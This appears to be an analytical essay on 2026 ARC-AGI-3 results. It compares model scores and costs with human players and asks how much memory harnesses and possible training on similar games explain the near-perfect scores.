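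Scores began to climb in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5, about four times the previous record. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest results, which the Foundation announced on 4 December.

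| Model | Reported | Foundation's harness (per cent) | Provider's memory settings (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

None of these models could enter the ARC Prize 2026 competition, because ARC Prize allows no internet access during evaluation and requires entrants to publish their code. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. In total, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 tracks.

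*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry that runs an open model with 176 billion parameters on a single graphics card. Its agents use short bursts of moves to test guesses about a game, and they keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which doesn't decide the prizes.

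GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with OpenAI's memory settings, scored 98.6 per cent. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. The Foundation had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. ARC Prize now sees an almost binary pattern, in which a leading model either fails to understand a game or plays it about as efficiently as people do.

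Comparing humans and models by number of actions favours the models somewhat. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished, however many moves it took, so they had little reason to think for a minute to save a keypress. A model can reason at length before each move without lowering its score. The models aren't told how the scoring works either, but they tend to reason before acting, which happens to suit it.

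### The bill

Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $342 a game. The Foundation paid its human participants $115 a session, which comes to $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished. Before bonuses, the model cost 27 times as much per attempt. But people often fail, and if half of their attempts succeed, each finished game costs about $31 in pay, including the bonus. The model then costs about 11 times as much.

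ARC Prize also compares Astra's price with the cost of the energy a human brain uses, which is much less favorable to Astra. A brain running on 20 watts uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes, which would cost 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents a game. Astra's price is about 500,000 times that. But this compares the cost of energy alone with a price that also covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps a profit. ARC Prize calls brain energy the closer proxy for comparison with AI. That would be true if OpenAI published how much energy the model used, but without that figure, human pay is the better comparison for Astra's price.

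With the standard harness, Astra cost more to run with reasoning switched off ($49,791) than at its highest reasoning setting ($26,098), and it scored only 35.2 per cent without reasoning. Thinking longer before each move probably lowered the total cost by reducing the number of moves.

### What the harness adds

A harness raises an agent's score if it lets the agent keep what it has learned or gives it strategies that somebody else worked out, but only the strategies are added knowledge.

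OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol focuses on memory. The Foundation's harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens, while a single late level can take people 50 moves.

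OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but the Foundation found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra. On games that Astra solved under both conditions, it used about half as many tokens with OpenAI's memory settings.

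Neither setting gives the model any outside information about the games. Retained reasoning is the model's own thinking during the test, and the summary covers its own earlier moves, so both count as experience. People in the test centre also kept their memories, so these settings make the comparison with people fairer.

The standard harness is still useful because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. A model can keep notes but has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize argues, perhaps rightly, that a future AGI should manage this, but it means the result depends on note-taking as well as learning. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on the standard harness but by only 2.5 points when each uses its provider's settings, so most of the gap seems to come from how well each model copes with the harness.

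Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses that were made to solve the test or that contain knowledge about its format. He accepted general settings that the provider didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He granted that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but thought it tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The Foundation now publishes results from both kinds of run.

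Chollet's rule classifies the clear cases well. The prompt that tells every model to win is part of the task. The notes that Astra wrote for itself are experience, even though they look like something a programmer prepared. In one game, for example, it invented a shorthand for the order in which to lengthen and shorten parts, and recorded the coordinates of each part's controls. The harness that the Foundation published, which scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, contains only stored answers.

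Code is a harder case. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write programs to search its own record of the game. The record is experience, but a program that searches it perfectly is a tool the human participants didn't have, so a tester should list it as a difference in equipment. The researchers also supplied the idea of using code this way, which counts as a small amount of added knowledge.

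With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0 on another. The Foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The example only partly supports this, because the Foundation had asked researchers to build harnesses around three other public games, and this harness still worked on one game its makers hadn't targeted. The example does show that Opus 4.6 could read the screens and play well under the right conditions, and that a model can score zero despite having these abilities.

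Instructions about method are more clearly added knowledge. Zeng, Wang and colleagues present a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35 per cent on the public games this way. With the same weights, it scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the figure a little. Testing a theory against observations is useful in almost any field, but people chose that strategy for this test and put it into the harness. A player who thought of it unaided would have shown more intelligence.

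The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent is real, but the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same kind of help from OpenAI's two settings and scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games. The change of model therefore explains a rise of at least 60 points, and the memory settings explain why the standard harness captured only part of it.

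### Quick learners or well-prepared ones?

The near-perfect scores could mean that machines now learn new tasks as efficiently as people, or that developers trained them on so many similar games that the machines already had most of the skill before the test.

The best evidence that the model learned is how few actions it took. Nobody can finish six levels in half the usual number of moves without knowing the rules, and the rules of the private games hadn't been published. The model must have worked most of them out during play, unless the games had leaked. Blind search can't explain the result, because it takes far too many moves. The Foundation also published examples of Astra's play. In a maze-like game, using a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. These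 examples are weaker evidence than the scores, since the Foundation presumably took them from public games, which could have been in the training data.

There is also good reason to suspect that developers prepared their models for the test. The Foundation warned that they could train a model on large numbers of artificial tasks resembling those in the test, as it believes happened with the earlier ARC tests. ARC-AGI-3 is well suited to such training because its format is public, the Foundation's game engine can run at 1,000 frames a second, and the software registers wins automatically, so nobody has to check the answers. The timing also fits, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and its successors had nearly finished the test within months. In the competition, where entrants have to disclose their methods, one of Frieder's selected submissions used weights trained, though not on the test games,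 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful play.

Astra's results at different reasoning settings also suggest that it didn't have to work out each game from scratch. With OpenAI's memory settings, it scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning switched off and 98.6 per cent at the highest setting. Otherwise, more reasoning should have helped more. However, a score near 100 leaves little room for improvement, and the run without reasoning cost about a third more, so the model may have done its thinking in its visible replies or through extra moves.

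None of this shows that OpenAI or any other company trained on lookalikes. Scores would also have risen rapidly if models had become better at learning, and the deleted reasoning had kept the July score artificially low. Without the training data, an outsider can't tell whether a company trained on lookalikes.

The two explanations also overlap. Practice on a million invented games could teach a model useful habits for a private one, such as trying every key once, watching for a bar that shrinks, and suspecting that matching shapes belong together. A model with these habits would still have to learn the private game's rules, but it would learn them faster. On the pragmatic view, the habits are relevant built-in knowledge. People have them too, from other video games and from the games they had already tried in the same session. So the scores are strong evidence that the models learn particular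 games in few moves, but weak evidence about how much preparation this took or whether people would need less.

The Foundation already has data that could narrow this down. For each game, it estimates the fewest moves that someone who fully understands the rules would need. Moves beyond that minimum are mostly exploration. If a model stays close to the minimum even on the first levels, where a newcomer has to experiment, it probably recognised the kind of game. If it experiments early and hardly at all later, it was learning. The Foundation could also move the same sort of game to an unfamiliar format, such as a network of connected rooms described in words, and test both the model and people on both versions. If the model was trained mainly on coloured grids, its performance should drop much more than theirs.

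The results also bear on the claim by Chollet and colleagues that AI reasoning reaches only as far as a model's knowledge covers. The low scores in March no longer appear to support this claim, since later models passed the test and a harness that discarded reasoning probably caused some of the early failures. But the high scores don't refute it, because the games report a win and are easy to imitate, so a developer could cover them in training.

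The Foundation regards Astra as a step change and accepts that it met the test's target, but doesn't call it an AGI. It had said at the launch that a top score wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI, and it notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Under the paper's standard, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency across all the private games, and Astra's score covers only the semi-private half. Commercial models can't take the fully private half, so the best guide to performance there is the competition's winning score of 72.56 per cent, from a system with far less computing power. According to Faisal, the Foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not only the application of known ones.
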